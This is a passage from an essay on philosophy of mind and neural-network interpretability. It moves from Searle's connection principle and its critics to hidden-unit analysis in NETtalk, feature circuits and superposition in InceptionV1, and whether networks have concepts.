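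Chomsky suspected that Searle was relying on introspection, as if people had an inner eye with a privileged view of their own minds. In his 1990 response, Searle denied that introspection exists. Seeing requires a difference between the act of seeing and the thing seen, and he thinks we generally can't draw that distinction for our own conscious states. He added that people know their own conscious states rather imperfectly. He said this dispute with Chomsky was about what exists, whereas their earlier one had been about evidence.

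### Rules in a data structure

Many scientists believe in the things that their most successful theories describe, and Chomsky's argument applies this policy. Jerry Hobbs defends the policy against Searle in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*. He complains that Searle keeps asserting, without argument, that there are only two kinds of thing, neurons and conscious experience. Someone that strict about what exists would apparently have to deny that there are immune systems, geological faults and nations.

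Hobbs distinguishes levels of description from levels of organisation. A level of description is a useful way of talking, and it becomes a level of organisation if something in nature turns out to behave roughly as described. Molecules and organs became levels of organisation, but a plant's aims did not, because the biochemistry was simple enough for biologists to do without them. Hobbs describes the common hope in cognitive science that intelligent behaviour depends on operations with symbols, these depend on something like a neural network, and the network depends on neurons. He says nobody yet knows whether the symbols will turn out to be a level of organisation, like organs, or only a way of talking, like a plant's aims.

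Hobbs also rejects Searle's claim that as-if mental states have no causal powers. He agrees that a rule on paper has none, but argues that a rule in a computer's data structures does, because the machine's procedures use it. A speech program, for example, might have a line that makes "ng" soft in words from "ng" verbs. If we delete the line, the program may start to say "blinger" with a hard g. A second program might pronounce every word the same way as the first, but do it by looking up the sound of the verb and adding "er", so it contains no such line. Hobbs's argument therefore supports the rule only in the first program, and we have to look inside a program to find out which kind it is.

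Searle took Hobbs to be conceding that all the contents in cognitive science are as-if, and replacing them with explanation by programs. This isn't quite fair to Hobbs, who thinks that symbolic operations might qualify for intrinsic intentionality because they belong to a large system of similar rules, some of which people consciously follow and often state. But he thinks it matters little whether they qualify, since intrinsic intentionality adds nothing to the explanation.

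Searle agrees that programs can explain what computers do. His own machine behaved as it did because it was running the text editor vi and not another called emacs. He says that whether brains also run programs is a separate question from the connection principle, and he could concede that they do without giving up his main argument. But he doesn't. In his 1992 book, he argues that something is a computation only relative to somebody who interprets it as one, except in a few cases where a conscious mind does the computing. On this view, the brain processes no information as far as its own workings go. Yet deleting the line changes the program's speech whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle can reply that the physical change made the difference and that "rule" is only our name for what we removed. If so, he and Hobbs agree about what happens in the machine but disagree about whether "rule"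 describes it literally.

### Could this very state have been conscious?

Hobbs and Chomsky defend unconscious rules directly, while Fodor and Lepore first ask what the connection principle means. They want a version that faces no obvious objection and conflicts with something cognitive scientists believe. Several plausible versions create no such conflict. Searle might mean that a creature that can never be conscious has no thoughts, but cognitive scientists study creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. He might mean that any unconscious thought could conceivably be conscious, but linguists never denied this. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that makes all the mental work of speaking open to introspection. Any English speaker who took it could report the rules, which would leave many linguists without work but wouldn't show that their theories were wrong.

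Or Searle might mean that for every unconscious thought, somebody could have a conscious thought with the same content. Linguists have such thoughts whenever they think about a rule of grammar. Searle's reply is to distinguish being conscious of a rule as an object from having a mental state that is itself conscious. Schröder (1995), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, argues that this distinction fails to do what Searle needs. It does seem to fit Block, who can write down the "nger" rule without becoming conscious of using it when he says "singer". But to rely on it, Searle has to apply the principle to individual states, so that each unconscious state must be one that could itself have been conscious.

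Fodor and Lepore argue that this version conflicts with cognitive science but isn't plausible. They start by noting that a state can't always change its kind and remain the same state. Somebody who doubts that it will rain might have believed it instead, but the belief would have been a different state from the doubt. A state is a doubt and not a belief at least partly because of what it causes the person to do. Whether a state is conscious also affects what it causes, as Searle himself insists. Becoming conscious might therefore change a state's effects enough to change its kind. The result would be a new state, and the old one could never have been conscious.

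Fodor and Lepore's example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People who can't quite recall a word often guess its first letter, number of syllables and stress correctly. According to one theory, each word has a mental representation, called a logogen, whose level of excitation varies between 0 and 1. The person becomes conscious of the word when the level passes a threshold. Just below the threshold, the logogen produces good guesses but not the word, while above it the effects are very different. Fodor and Lepore suggest that being below the threshold may be essential to the tip-of-the-tongue state. If so, no event of having a word on the tip of one's tongue could have been an event of remembering it.

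They don't claim to know this is true, and they call their objection technical. The example is open to doubt because the logogen stays the same and only its level changes. Whether the two levels are two states or one state at two strengths depends on how we count states, which has little to do with consciousness. But if the connection principle is about individual states, Searle needs an answer that holds in every case, and he hasn't given one.

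Searle (1994), in *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious*, tried to avoid the problem. González-Castán quotes him as saying that the mistake is to think of conscious and unconscious mental states as two types of object. In Searle's view, there is only the brain, and talk of an unconscious mental state is talk of the brain's causal powers. He repeated his comparison with poison. On this account, the brain only has to be able to cause the conscious thought, so no state has to stay the same while it becomes conscious.

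This answers Fodor and Lepore, but González-Castán objects that a seed can cause a tree and nobody calls the seed an unconscious tree. The answer also leads back to Block's objection, because Searle must now say under what circumstances the brain has to be able to cause the thought. If the imaginary pill only removes a blockage, every rule a linguist proposes could pass Searle's test. If the pill gives the brain a new power, Searle must justify saying so with a reason that doesn't also apply to the Less Conscious People.

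### Where else aspectual shape might come from

Ludwig's dilemma was that Searle's argument either assumes, without proof, that a sleeper's neurons aren't enough for aspectual shape, or implies that neurons aren't enough even for conscious thoughts, which Searle denies. Ludwig says several of the original commentators had made similar objections, and he considers Searle's 1990 reply. Searle answered that a description of neurons is not yet a description of aspectual shape, and that no aspectual shape is manifest while a state is completely unconscious.

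Ludwig objects that a description of neurons leaves out the aspectual shape of conscious states too, so Searle still hasn't shown that only unconscious states depend on something else. He thinks Searle should have asked instead what makes an unconscious state belong to one person and not another. He believes the answer leads to something like the connection principle, but he leaves the argument for another occasion. The obvious answer is that the state belongs to the person whose brain it is in, so the argument would have to show why that isn't enough.

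In *Intention itself will disappear when its mechanisms are known*, the psychologist Bruce Bridgeman (1990) proposes that the brain constructs aspectual shape when it retrieves a memory, an idea that might have helped Searle. He compares this to a text on his computer's disk, which has no margins, lines or paragraphs until the computer displays it. But the disk does hold the words in order, and the difference between wanting water and wanting H2O seems more like a difference between words than between margins. Bridgeman also doesn't share Searle's commitment to intentionality, since he expects scientists to abandon it as they discover the mechanisms.

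Block thinks that cognitive scientists' main reply is to find another source of aspectual shape. He mentions the language of thought theory, on which people think in sentences of an inner code. Someone could then want water but not H2O because the inner sentence contains one symbol and not the other, whether or not they are conscious of it. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) turns instead to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose theory of proper functions defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness. Roughly, a state's content depends on what the mechanisms that produce and use it were selected to do. Searle would ask what makes the inner symbol mean water, and he would answer Millikan that functions depend on our interests. But his argument requires consciousness to be the only candidate source of aspectual shape, and these theories at least show that there are others.

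### From the pattern to what is inside

When speakers call someone a "blinger" with a soft g, we can infer that they have more than a memorised list. If they would give the fish a hard g, we can also infer that something inside them registers whether a word comes from a verb. Neither inference depends on whether they could become conscious of anything. But we can't infer that they have Block's rule, because a speaker who says the verb and adds "er" would sound the same. Chomsky is right that the best theory is a guide to what exists, but two theories can predict speech equally well and still differ about what happens inside the speaker. We would need evidence that distinguishes the two theories to support one rule over the other.

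With a neural network, researchers can look for such evidence directly. Suppose a network that turns text into speech has an intermediate state that is active for "singer" and "ringer" but not for "finger" or "anger", and a researcher labels it "comes from a verb". If switching the state on while the network reads "finger" removes the hard g, the label passes the input-output test adapted from Searle's principle. The network might still contain no rule about verbs. The state could affect the g through ordinary weights, which Searle would call an association pattern, and he would consider the label a case of as-if intentionality.

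The researcher could also have chosen the label "leave out the g", which fits the same four words and predicts the same result for "finger". To choose between the labels, the researcher would have to find out whether the state affects anything else that depends on whether a word comes from a verb, such as how the network stresses the rest of the sentence. If it affects only the g, the intervention hasn't shown enough about the state's role to justify the label about verbs.

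## A network that reads aloud and the debate over hidden units

NETtalk is a neural network that turns English text into speech sounds. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained it on examples of correct pronunciation and gave it no pronunciation rules. Commercial systems of the time, such as DECtalk, looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest.

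NETtalk could not have learned Block's rule for "singer" and "finger", because it receives only seven letters at a time and has no information about which words come from verbs. It would pronounce "blinger" the same way whether the word meant someone who blings or a kind of fish. It still gets most English sounds right, which made it a useful example for philosophers who disagreed about whether the steps between input and output mean anything.

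### From letters to sounds

The input layer has seven groups of 29 units, one group for each letter in view. In each group, 26 units stand for letters of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one unit is on at a time. The text moves through a seven-letter window one letter at a time, and the network has to give the sound of the middle letter. The three letters on either side provide context, such as the "a" that makes the "c" in "cat" hard.

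These 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Each hidden and output unit applies the function

$$f(E) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-E}}$$

to $E$, the weighted sum of its inputs. The function is a smooth version of the threshold in the exclusive-or network. Most of the output units stand for features of speech, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or how high a vowel is, and five mark stress and syllable boundaries. A program compares the 26 output numbers with the code for each speech sound, or phoneme, and chooses the closest.

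The weights start as small random numbers. After each word, a procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the output errors and adjusts all 18,629 weights to reduce those errors. Early in training, the network distinguished vowels from consonants but used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so it seemed to babble. After ten passes through 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech, listeners could understand it. After 50 passes, 95% of its phonemes were correct, and it scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child.

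Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks on the 1,000 most common English words. A version with 120 hidden units got 98% of the phonemes right. On a dictionary of 20,012 words, it then got 77% right before any further training and 90% after five passes. It can't have done this by memorising the dictionary, which takes up nearly 2,000,000 bits, while the standard network's weights hold about 80,000 by Sejnowski and Rosenberg's estimate.

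They also tried a version with no hidden units, in which the inputs fed the outputs directly. It reached 82% on the common words, so a network can do much of this task without any intermediate states that could have a meaning.

### Vowels and consonants in the hidden layer

To find out what the hidden units contribute, Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined an 80-unit network that had reached 95% accuracy on the common words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given letter. A few had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities.

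They then looked at the hidden layer as a whole. They listed 79 correspondences between letters and sounds, such as "c" pronounced as k, and for each one they averaged every hidden unit's activation over all its cases. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. A clustering program joined the closest points into groups, then the closest groups into larger ones, until they formed a tree.

The main division in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Among the vowels, different sounds of the same letter tended to group together, while the consonants grouped more by how they sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another, but the three trees differed only in some details.

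The output codes help explain the division between vowels and consonants. Sejnowski and Rosenberg assigned a height to vowels but not to ordinary consonants, and marked stress only on vowels. The network therefore has to distinguish the two to get its outputs right, and in the standard design all the information about the letters reaches the outputs through the hidden layer. The finer groups are more informative, since nothing in the task obviously requires vowels to group by letter and consonants by sound. But the averages show only how the 79 chosen correspondences are arranged, and they hide any variation between words.

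### Searle's accidental defence of connectionism

The classic source of the endpoints-only view is Searle's remark, on pages 246 and 247 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, that some neural networks show how a system could work without meaning in the steps between input and output. He writes there that he has "quite inadvertently" arrived at a defence of connectionism, the approach that explains mental abilities with networks of simple units.

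Searle's defence depends on whether a theory attributes content to the steps between input and output. His connection principle excludes deep unconscious rules, so he considers a theory that relies on them incoherent before anyone has tested it. The principle doesn't exclude a theory stated only in terms of weights and activations, because such a theory attributes no content to those steps. Searle adds that all the existing connectionist models may turn out to be wrong, but because of how the brain happens to work rather than because they are incoherent.

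Searle also thought that people accept deep unconscious rules partly because they can't see how else the mind could work. He doesn't name a network in this passage, but NETtalk is a good example of an alternative for pronunciation. Its units convert letters into sounds by weighted sums, and Searle could treat the result as an association pattern. But connectionists who say that the patterns in a person's hidden layers have content of their own must explain how that content could become conscious, just as believers in deep unconscious rules must.

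Despite this defence, Searle is no more willing to believe that computers can think. He uses the name "strong artificial intelligence" for the view that running the right program with the right inputs and outputs is enough to give a computer thoughts and understanding. His best-known argument against it is the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a program by hand and produces fluent Chinese answers without understanding them. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, even if the program simulates a network.

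When Searle defends connectionism, he is discussing what scientists need to posit between perception and speech in a brain that already has a mind. NETtalk has no mind at either end, and one of its input units stands for "c" because Sejnowski and Rosenberg decided that it would. On Searle's account, then, even NETtalk's inputs and outputs have only the meaning that people give them.

### Meaning in patterns

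A connectionist can reject unconscious rules and still think that the steps between input and output have meaning. Smolensky (1988) holds in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that ordinary concepts correspond to patterns of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. A single unit doesn't stand for an ordinary concept, but it may stand for a finer feature. His example is a network that forms the past tense of English verbs. People who use the network think of words such as "go" and "went", but its units stand for features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

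Smolensky also thinks that descriptions in terms of concepts are only approximate when people act by intuition or practised skill. The exact laws are equations about units and weights, and the conceptual description approximates them roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. This gives some support to both sides, since the steps between input and output have meaning, but predicting exactly what the network will do requires the values of its units and weights.

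Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, uses a similar picture to answer Searle's argument that no program suffices for a mind. Searle argues that programs consist only of formal rules, or syntax, that minds have meaning, and that syntax is not enough for meaning. Chalmers finds this plausible for traditional programs. Such a program might manipulate a symbol labelled ELEPHANT, but the label is arbitrary, and the program would run just as well if APPLE replaced every ELEPHANT.

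In a connectionist network, the program manipulates units and connections, and Chalmers agrees that these mean nothing individually. The representations are patterns that result from this activity, and their internal structure affects what happens next. If someone swapped the pattern for "elephant" with the pattern for "dog", the network would stop working properly. Chalmers therefore weakens Searle's premise to allow that formal rules at one level may be sufficient for meaning at a higher level, though never at their own. He points out that neurons obey the laws of physics without regard to meaning, yet brains have thoughts.

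Searle could reply that obeying physical laws is different from running a program, since he thinks something is a program only relative to an interpreter. The argument from structure also has a gap. The structure of a key's notches matters to how the key works, and swapping the notches of two keys would make both useless, but a key isn't about its lock. Chalmers himself concludes only that structured patterns are much more plausible candidates for meaning than arbitrary symbols.

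The particular pattern matters less than the example of the elephant and the dog suggests. Suppose we reorder NETtalk's 80 hidden units and move each unit's weights with it. The pattern for every letter changes, but the outputs and the distances between the patterns stay the same. If anything in the hidden layer has a meaning, that meaning probably depends on how the patterns relate to one another.

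### Regions in a space of activations

The philosopher Paul Churchland, who used NETtalk as an example in his 1989 book *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, argues that these relations give hidden states their content. He treats each hidden unit's activation as a coordinate, so every input produces a point in an 80-dimensional space. Training divides this space into a region for vowels and another for consonants, each containing smaller regions. In his view, this division is what the network has learned, and a state's content depends on where its point lies relative to the others.

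This explains how three networks with different weights could have learned the same thing. It also makes Churchland an unusual opponent of the endpoints-only view, because he expects neuroscience to do away with beliefs and desires. He thinks the steps between input and output have plenty of content, but that little of it resembles the sentences we use to report people's beliefs.

Distance can be misleading, though. NETtalk's output units depend on the hidden layer only through 26 weighted sums,

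$$E_k = \sum_{j=1}^{80} w_{kj}\,h_j, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 26,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is its weight to output unit $k$, leaving out the constant thresholds. Since there are 80 activations and only 26 sums, there must be at least 54 independent directions in which the hidden point could move without changing any output. Two points may therefore be far apart in ways that the network never uses. The clustering program counted those differences along with the others, so the tree alone can't show which groups matter to pronunciation.

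### Can a network's beliefs be separate causes?

Churchland's doubts about beliefs raise a further problem, because we normally treat beliefs as separate causes. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) illustrate this with Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he concludes the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to conclude this, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

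To show how a network might differ, Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though it had not been trained on either. They then trained Network B on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs".

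The two networks differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of Network B that held the extra statement. Each statement was stored across many weights, all of which helped to store many other statements too. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored statement helped to cause a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works like this, which they did not claim, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

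Some critics suggested that the network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in its four hidden units when it receives that statement. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things, but the pattern disappears with the next input. Other critics proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The disposition lasts long enough, but the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so we still can't say that one was active and another wasn't. Ramsey and colleagues admit that an undiscovered way of storing statements separately would seriously undermine their argument, but see no reason to expect one.

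Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, gives the main reply, which is that a stored statement can be a cause even if it is spread over many weights and no separate part of the network stores it. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists can treat as a single cause even if the chemical structure that makes it up has no separate role in biochemistry. Egan also reports that Forster and Saidel described a simple network in which a single distributed representation can be added or removed.

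Egan's reply defeats the general argument, but it doesn't show how to find out which belief Clouseau used. Forster and Saidel's network suggests a way. If we could remove the belief about the hotel and leave the belief about the train, we could see whether Clouseau still reached his conclusion. Networks A and B are poor test cases because they judge one statement at a time and never draw a conclusion from two others, which is partly why it is hard to say which belief they used in an inference.

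This dispute also has little bearing on NETtalk's groups. Ramsey and colleagues object that a passing pattern doesn't last long enough to be a belief, but a label such as "vowel" only has to describe what the hidden layer is doing while the network processes one letter.

### What the groups would have to predict

The label "vowel" passes the input half of the input-output test, since vowels and consonants produce clearly different average patterns. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not test the output half. They damaged the network by adding random amounts to all its weights, which shows how robust it is but not what any group does.

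Replacing the whole hidden pattern for "c" with the pattern for "a" would make the network produce the sound of "a", whatever the pattern meant, because the outputs depend only on the hidden layer. A better intervention would add only the average difference between the vowel patterns and the consonant patterns. Since the output units take weighted sums, this would change each sum by exactly its average difference between vowels and consonants. We therefore know in advance that it would move the output towards a vowel, though perhaps not far enough to change the phoneme. Even if the phoneme changed, the result would fit the label "produce a vowel" as well as "this letter is a vowel", because only one layer of weights lies between the hidden units and the output.

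So the groups don't refute the endpoints-only view. Its defenders never denied that researchers could find patterns in the middle. They denied only that an explanation has to give those patterns meanings. The groups would still be more than a redescription of the mechanism if they helped us predict something we wouldn't expect from the inputs and outputs.

NETtalk's output codes are enough to explain one mistake that might seem to be a case of this. The network often confused similar sounds, such as the "th" in "thesis" and the "th" in "these", but rarely confused a vowel with a consonant. The codes for the two "th" sounds differ only in voicing.

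The vowels would make a better test. In the output code, the vowel of "gave" differs from the vowel of "bite" in one unit and from the vowel of "have" in three. If a researcher slightly disturbed the hidden activations while the network processed the "a" in "gave", one would expect from the codes alone that the output would slip towards the vowel of "bite". One would expect "have" from the hidden groups, because the sounds of one letter tend to lie close together there. If the output did slip towards "have", a defender of the endpoints-only view could still calculate the slip from the weights. But the weights differ in each of the three networks, and someone who knew the groups could predict the slip in all three without that calculation.

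## A car detector in an image network

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found groups in NETtalk only by looking at the hidden layer as a whole, but Chris Olah and colleagues thought that researchers could understand InceptionV1 unit by unit, and even weight by weight, if they spent enough time on it. Their founding essay, *Zoom In*, makes three claims:

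1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in the space of activations, and often to single units.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presents its claims as speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the one about how cells form was badly wrong.

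Olah and colleagues also meant their claims as advice on how to understand networks, which brings them close to the meaningful-steps view. In the slides for his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares a network to a program in which nobody has yet worked out what any variable stands for. He says we can understand the weights only if we first understand the units they connect.

### Wheels below, windows above

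InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Two connected units therefore share a small grid of weights instead of a single weight. At position $p$, a unit adds up

$$E(p) = b + \sum_i \sum_d w_i(d)\,a_i(p+d)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer before, $d$ runs over the positions in the grid, and $b$ is a constant. If $E(p)$ is negative, the unit's activation is zero. A positive weight at the bottom of the grid means that the earlier unit excites the later one when it is active just below the centre.

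One unit in the second half of the network responds to cars. *Zoom In* explains it by three units in the layer before, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The window unit excites the car unit from the top of the grid and inhibits it from the bottom. The wheel unit does the opposite, and the car-body unit excites it mainly from the bottom. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Earlier unit | Weight above the centre | Weight below the centre |
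|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Car body | 0 | +1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

A car on the road has its windows above and its body and wheels below, which gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. An upside-down car has the same parts, but its wheels and body are above and its windows below, which gives −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, so the car unit stays at zero.

With the labels, we can predict this before showing the network an upside-down car. We couldn't predict it from the weights alone, because we wouldn't know that the picture activates one earlier unit above the centre and another below it. Someone who holds the endpoints-only view could run the network on the picture and record the result, but the labels also explain it.

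The prediction depends on accurate labels for the earlier units. If the "wheel" unit also responds to clocks, a window above a clock might excite the car unit. The weights are also slightly simplified. In many parts of InceptionV1, an extra step lies between the two units. Olah and colleagues multiply that step's weights into the grid, which leaves out one place where the network sets negative numbers to zero.

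### Seven arguments about curves

Because each label depends on earlier ones, Olah and colleagues wanted at least one that sceptics would accept. They chose a family of units, only a few layers from the image, that seem to detect curves. Each member of the family responds to curves at a different angle. *Zoom In* offers seven arguments for the label:

| Argument | What the researchers did | What it connects the unit to |
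|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Adjusted an image until the unit was as active as possible, and got curves | Inputs |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that activate the unit strongly or moderately | Inputs |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with known angles and radii | Inputs |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs until one curve unit stopped responding and the next began | Inputs |
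| Implementation | Worked out from the weights how earlier line and curve units produce the response | Earlier states |
| Use | Checked which later units rely on it, such as units for circles and spirals | Later states |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights by hand to follow the same method, and got similar responses | Earlier states and inputs |

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues carried out the last of these in full. Their handmade units approximated the real ones across a range of angles and radii.

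None of the seven arguments depends only on a researcher's impression, but several need someone to judge whether a picture shows a curve. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. Images with clear curves mostly had high activations. Images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation.

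Much of the rest came from images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. Cammarata and colleagues made pictures of what had excited the unit in those images, and many showed faint curves. Cammarata had missed some of them, partly because looking at hundreds of curves had produced afterimages. The group concluded that the unit is sometimes better than a person at finding curves. This may be true, but if researchers count every disagreement as a human error, no photograph can show that the label is wrong.

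The drawn curves avoid this problem, because the researchers know what they drew. The right curve can raise the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp angles produce a weaker response, which grows as the researchers round off the corner. However, barely visible changes to a curve can alter the response by several standard deviations, so "curve at this angle" describes the unit's behaviour only roughly.

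A unit in the next layer seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so *Curve Detectors* instead describes it as a detector of tilted circles, but notes that this wording is a judgment call. The choice resembles the one between "the head is turning" and "the fluid is moving" when describing the nerve in the eye reflex.

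Researchers who argue this way already apply most of the input-output test adapted from Searle's principle. They have plenty of evidence about inputs but less about effects, because the argument from use relies on reading the weights to the next layer and doesn't trace effects through to the network's answer. Olah and colleagues accept a stricter standard. They write that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change, and they planned to test their account of a circuit for dog heads this way. Barez and colleagues have since combined the input and effect requirements in a definition, under which a feature's activation must predict a concept and also be causally relevant to it.

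### Cat faces and car fronts

A later unit of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization of the unit produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which have nothing obvious in common, though they might share some subtle property. *Zoom In* calls such units polysemantic.

The label "cat face" fails the input half of the test, because cars activate the unit too. "Cat face, cat leg or car front" passes that half, but is much less useful for interpreting the weights. If the unit excites a later one, the connection might be there to detect cats, with the response to cars as an unwanted side effect. Two connected units with five meanings each have 25 possible connections between meanings, all of which share one set of weights.

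The car circuit shows how units like this can arise. InceptionV1 has a unit for cars, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network store more features than it has units. Superposition works here as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image.

A layer with only two units can store three features in this way. We give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

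$$\phi_{\text{car}} = (1, 0), \qquad \phi_{\text{cat}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \phi_{\text{dog}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of whatever is in the picture. To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For a picture of a car, this gives 1 for "car". "Cat" and "dog" both give −1/2, which becomes zero, so the next layer correctly detects only a car. Neither unit in the earlier layer has a simple label. The first, for example, is positive for cars and negative for both cats and dogs.

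The drawback is that features interfere with each other when they occur together. A picture of a car and a cat gives 1/2 for each, and in a picture with all three the directions cancel out, so the layer contains no trace of any of them. Interventions have side effects for the same reason. Adding the car direction while the network processes a picture of a cat raises "car" from 0 to 1/2, but it also lowers "cat" from 1 to 1/2, which someone relying on the label "car" would not expect. These side effects can be much smaller in a large layer, because a space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular.

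*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. Small networks were trained to compress five features into two units and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the networks stored more than two, with some interference between them. Networks that never replaced negative numbers with zero did not store more than two. The features were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

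A unit can also have several meanings without superposition. In the recoded exclusive-or network, each hidden unit mixed OR with AND, even though there were two units for two features. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws this distinction and also illustrates how rarely single units have simple descriptions. When the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 units of an older model, GPT-2, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 units.

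Mixed units are compatible with the claim that features are directions, provided that researchers can find the directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to look for them. The family of curve units had gaps at some angles, and Gorton found curve features that fill several of these gaps. The autoencoder also split a unit that responded to two very different curves mainly into two features, one for each curve. A leftover feature still responded to both curves, but it shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

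### Categories that nobody taught

InceptionV1's training labels included dog breeds, so its dog detectors are not very surprising. In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio is interested in categories that no label mentions. In experiments by David Bau and colleagues, networks trained to classify places, such as cafeterias and cemeteries, contained units for beds, cars and trees. To find such units, researchers compared the parts of a photograph where each unit was most active with outlines that people had drawn around objects. Other people then named what they saw in those parts, without a list to choose from.

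Bau and colleagues also studied networks that turn random numbers into realistic pictures. In one that produced pictures of conference rooms, about 20 of the 512 units in a layer were responsible for curtains. As they switched these units off one by one, more and more curtains disappeared, while other objects appeared as often as before. Switching on the units for doors could add a door to a building, but usually not to the sky.

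López-Rubio treats both kinds of network as having learned visual categories, but the evidence for each covers a different half of the input-output test. Matching outlines connects the "bed" unit to inputs but doesn't show how the unit affects the network's output. The curtain units clearly affect the output, but their network's input is a list of random numbers, and no such list can fit the label "curtain". Applying the test to a picture generator therefore requires either deciding what counts as a suitable input or accepting a label that only describes an effect.

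López-Rubio concludes that many visual categories are universal and not arbitrary. People choose the word "tree" only after training, so the category itself must have come from the images. This is a good argument against the suspicion that researchers put the categories into the network, but it doesn't show that the categories are independent of human interests. López-Rubio notes that the same kind of network learns to detect tables from images of kitchens, beds from bedrooms and trees from parks. People decided that kitchens and bedrooms were worth telling apart, and stoves and beds help to distinguish them partly because people cook in one and sleep in the other.

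### Roles without names

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, thinks it is too early to say that networks have concepts, and proposes instead that they have functional concept proxies. An internal state is a proxy for a concept if it plays the same causal role as the concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in at least one task outside that set. For example, a unit for trees might play the role of the concept "tree" when the network draws a park, but not when somebody asks whether trees need water.

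Boge accepts that Searle's view that even unconscious content depends on consciousness would be a reason to deny that present networks have concepts. But he relies more on how concepts connect to one another. Some units in Bau and colleagues' generators produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. If a network treats smudges as part of a bedroom in the same way as beds, Boge doubts that either means anything to it, and thinks it has only learned which patterns of pixels go together.

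The smudges are weaker evidence than this suggests. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused the smudges, so the network could still produce beds without those units. A network with some meaningless units may still have good concepts. Boge's stronger argument is that the unit's role is limited, since a unit that puts beds in bedrooms needn't be connected to anything about sleep. The label "bed" can therefore correctly describe what the unit does in this network, but it is wrong if readers take it to include everything they know about beds.

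He is also concerned about proxies for properties that people have no concept of. In one experiment he describes, a network called SciNet learned to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum from its past positions. All the information had to pass through three units. One tracked the pendulum's damping and another its spring constant, while the third was barely active. The researchers discovered this by plotting the units against constants they already knew. If the network had found a useful quantity that no physicist had thought of, they wouldn't have known what to plot.

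Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Boge imagines the reverse, in which a network succeeds by using a real pattern that scientists don't understand.

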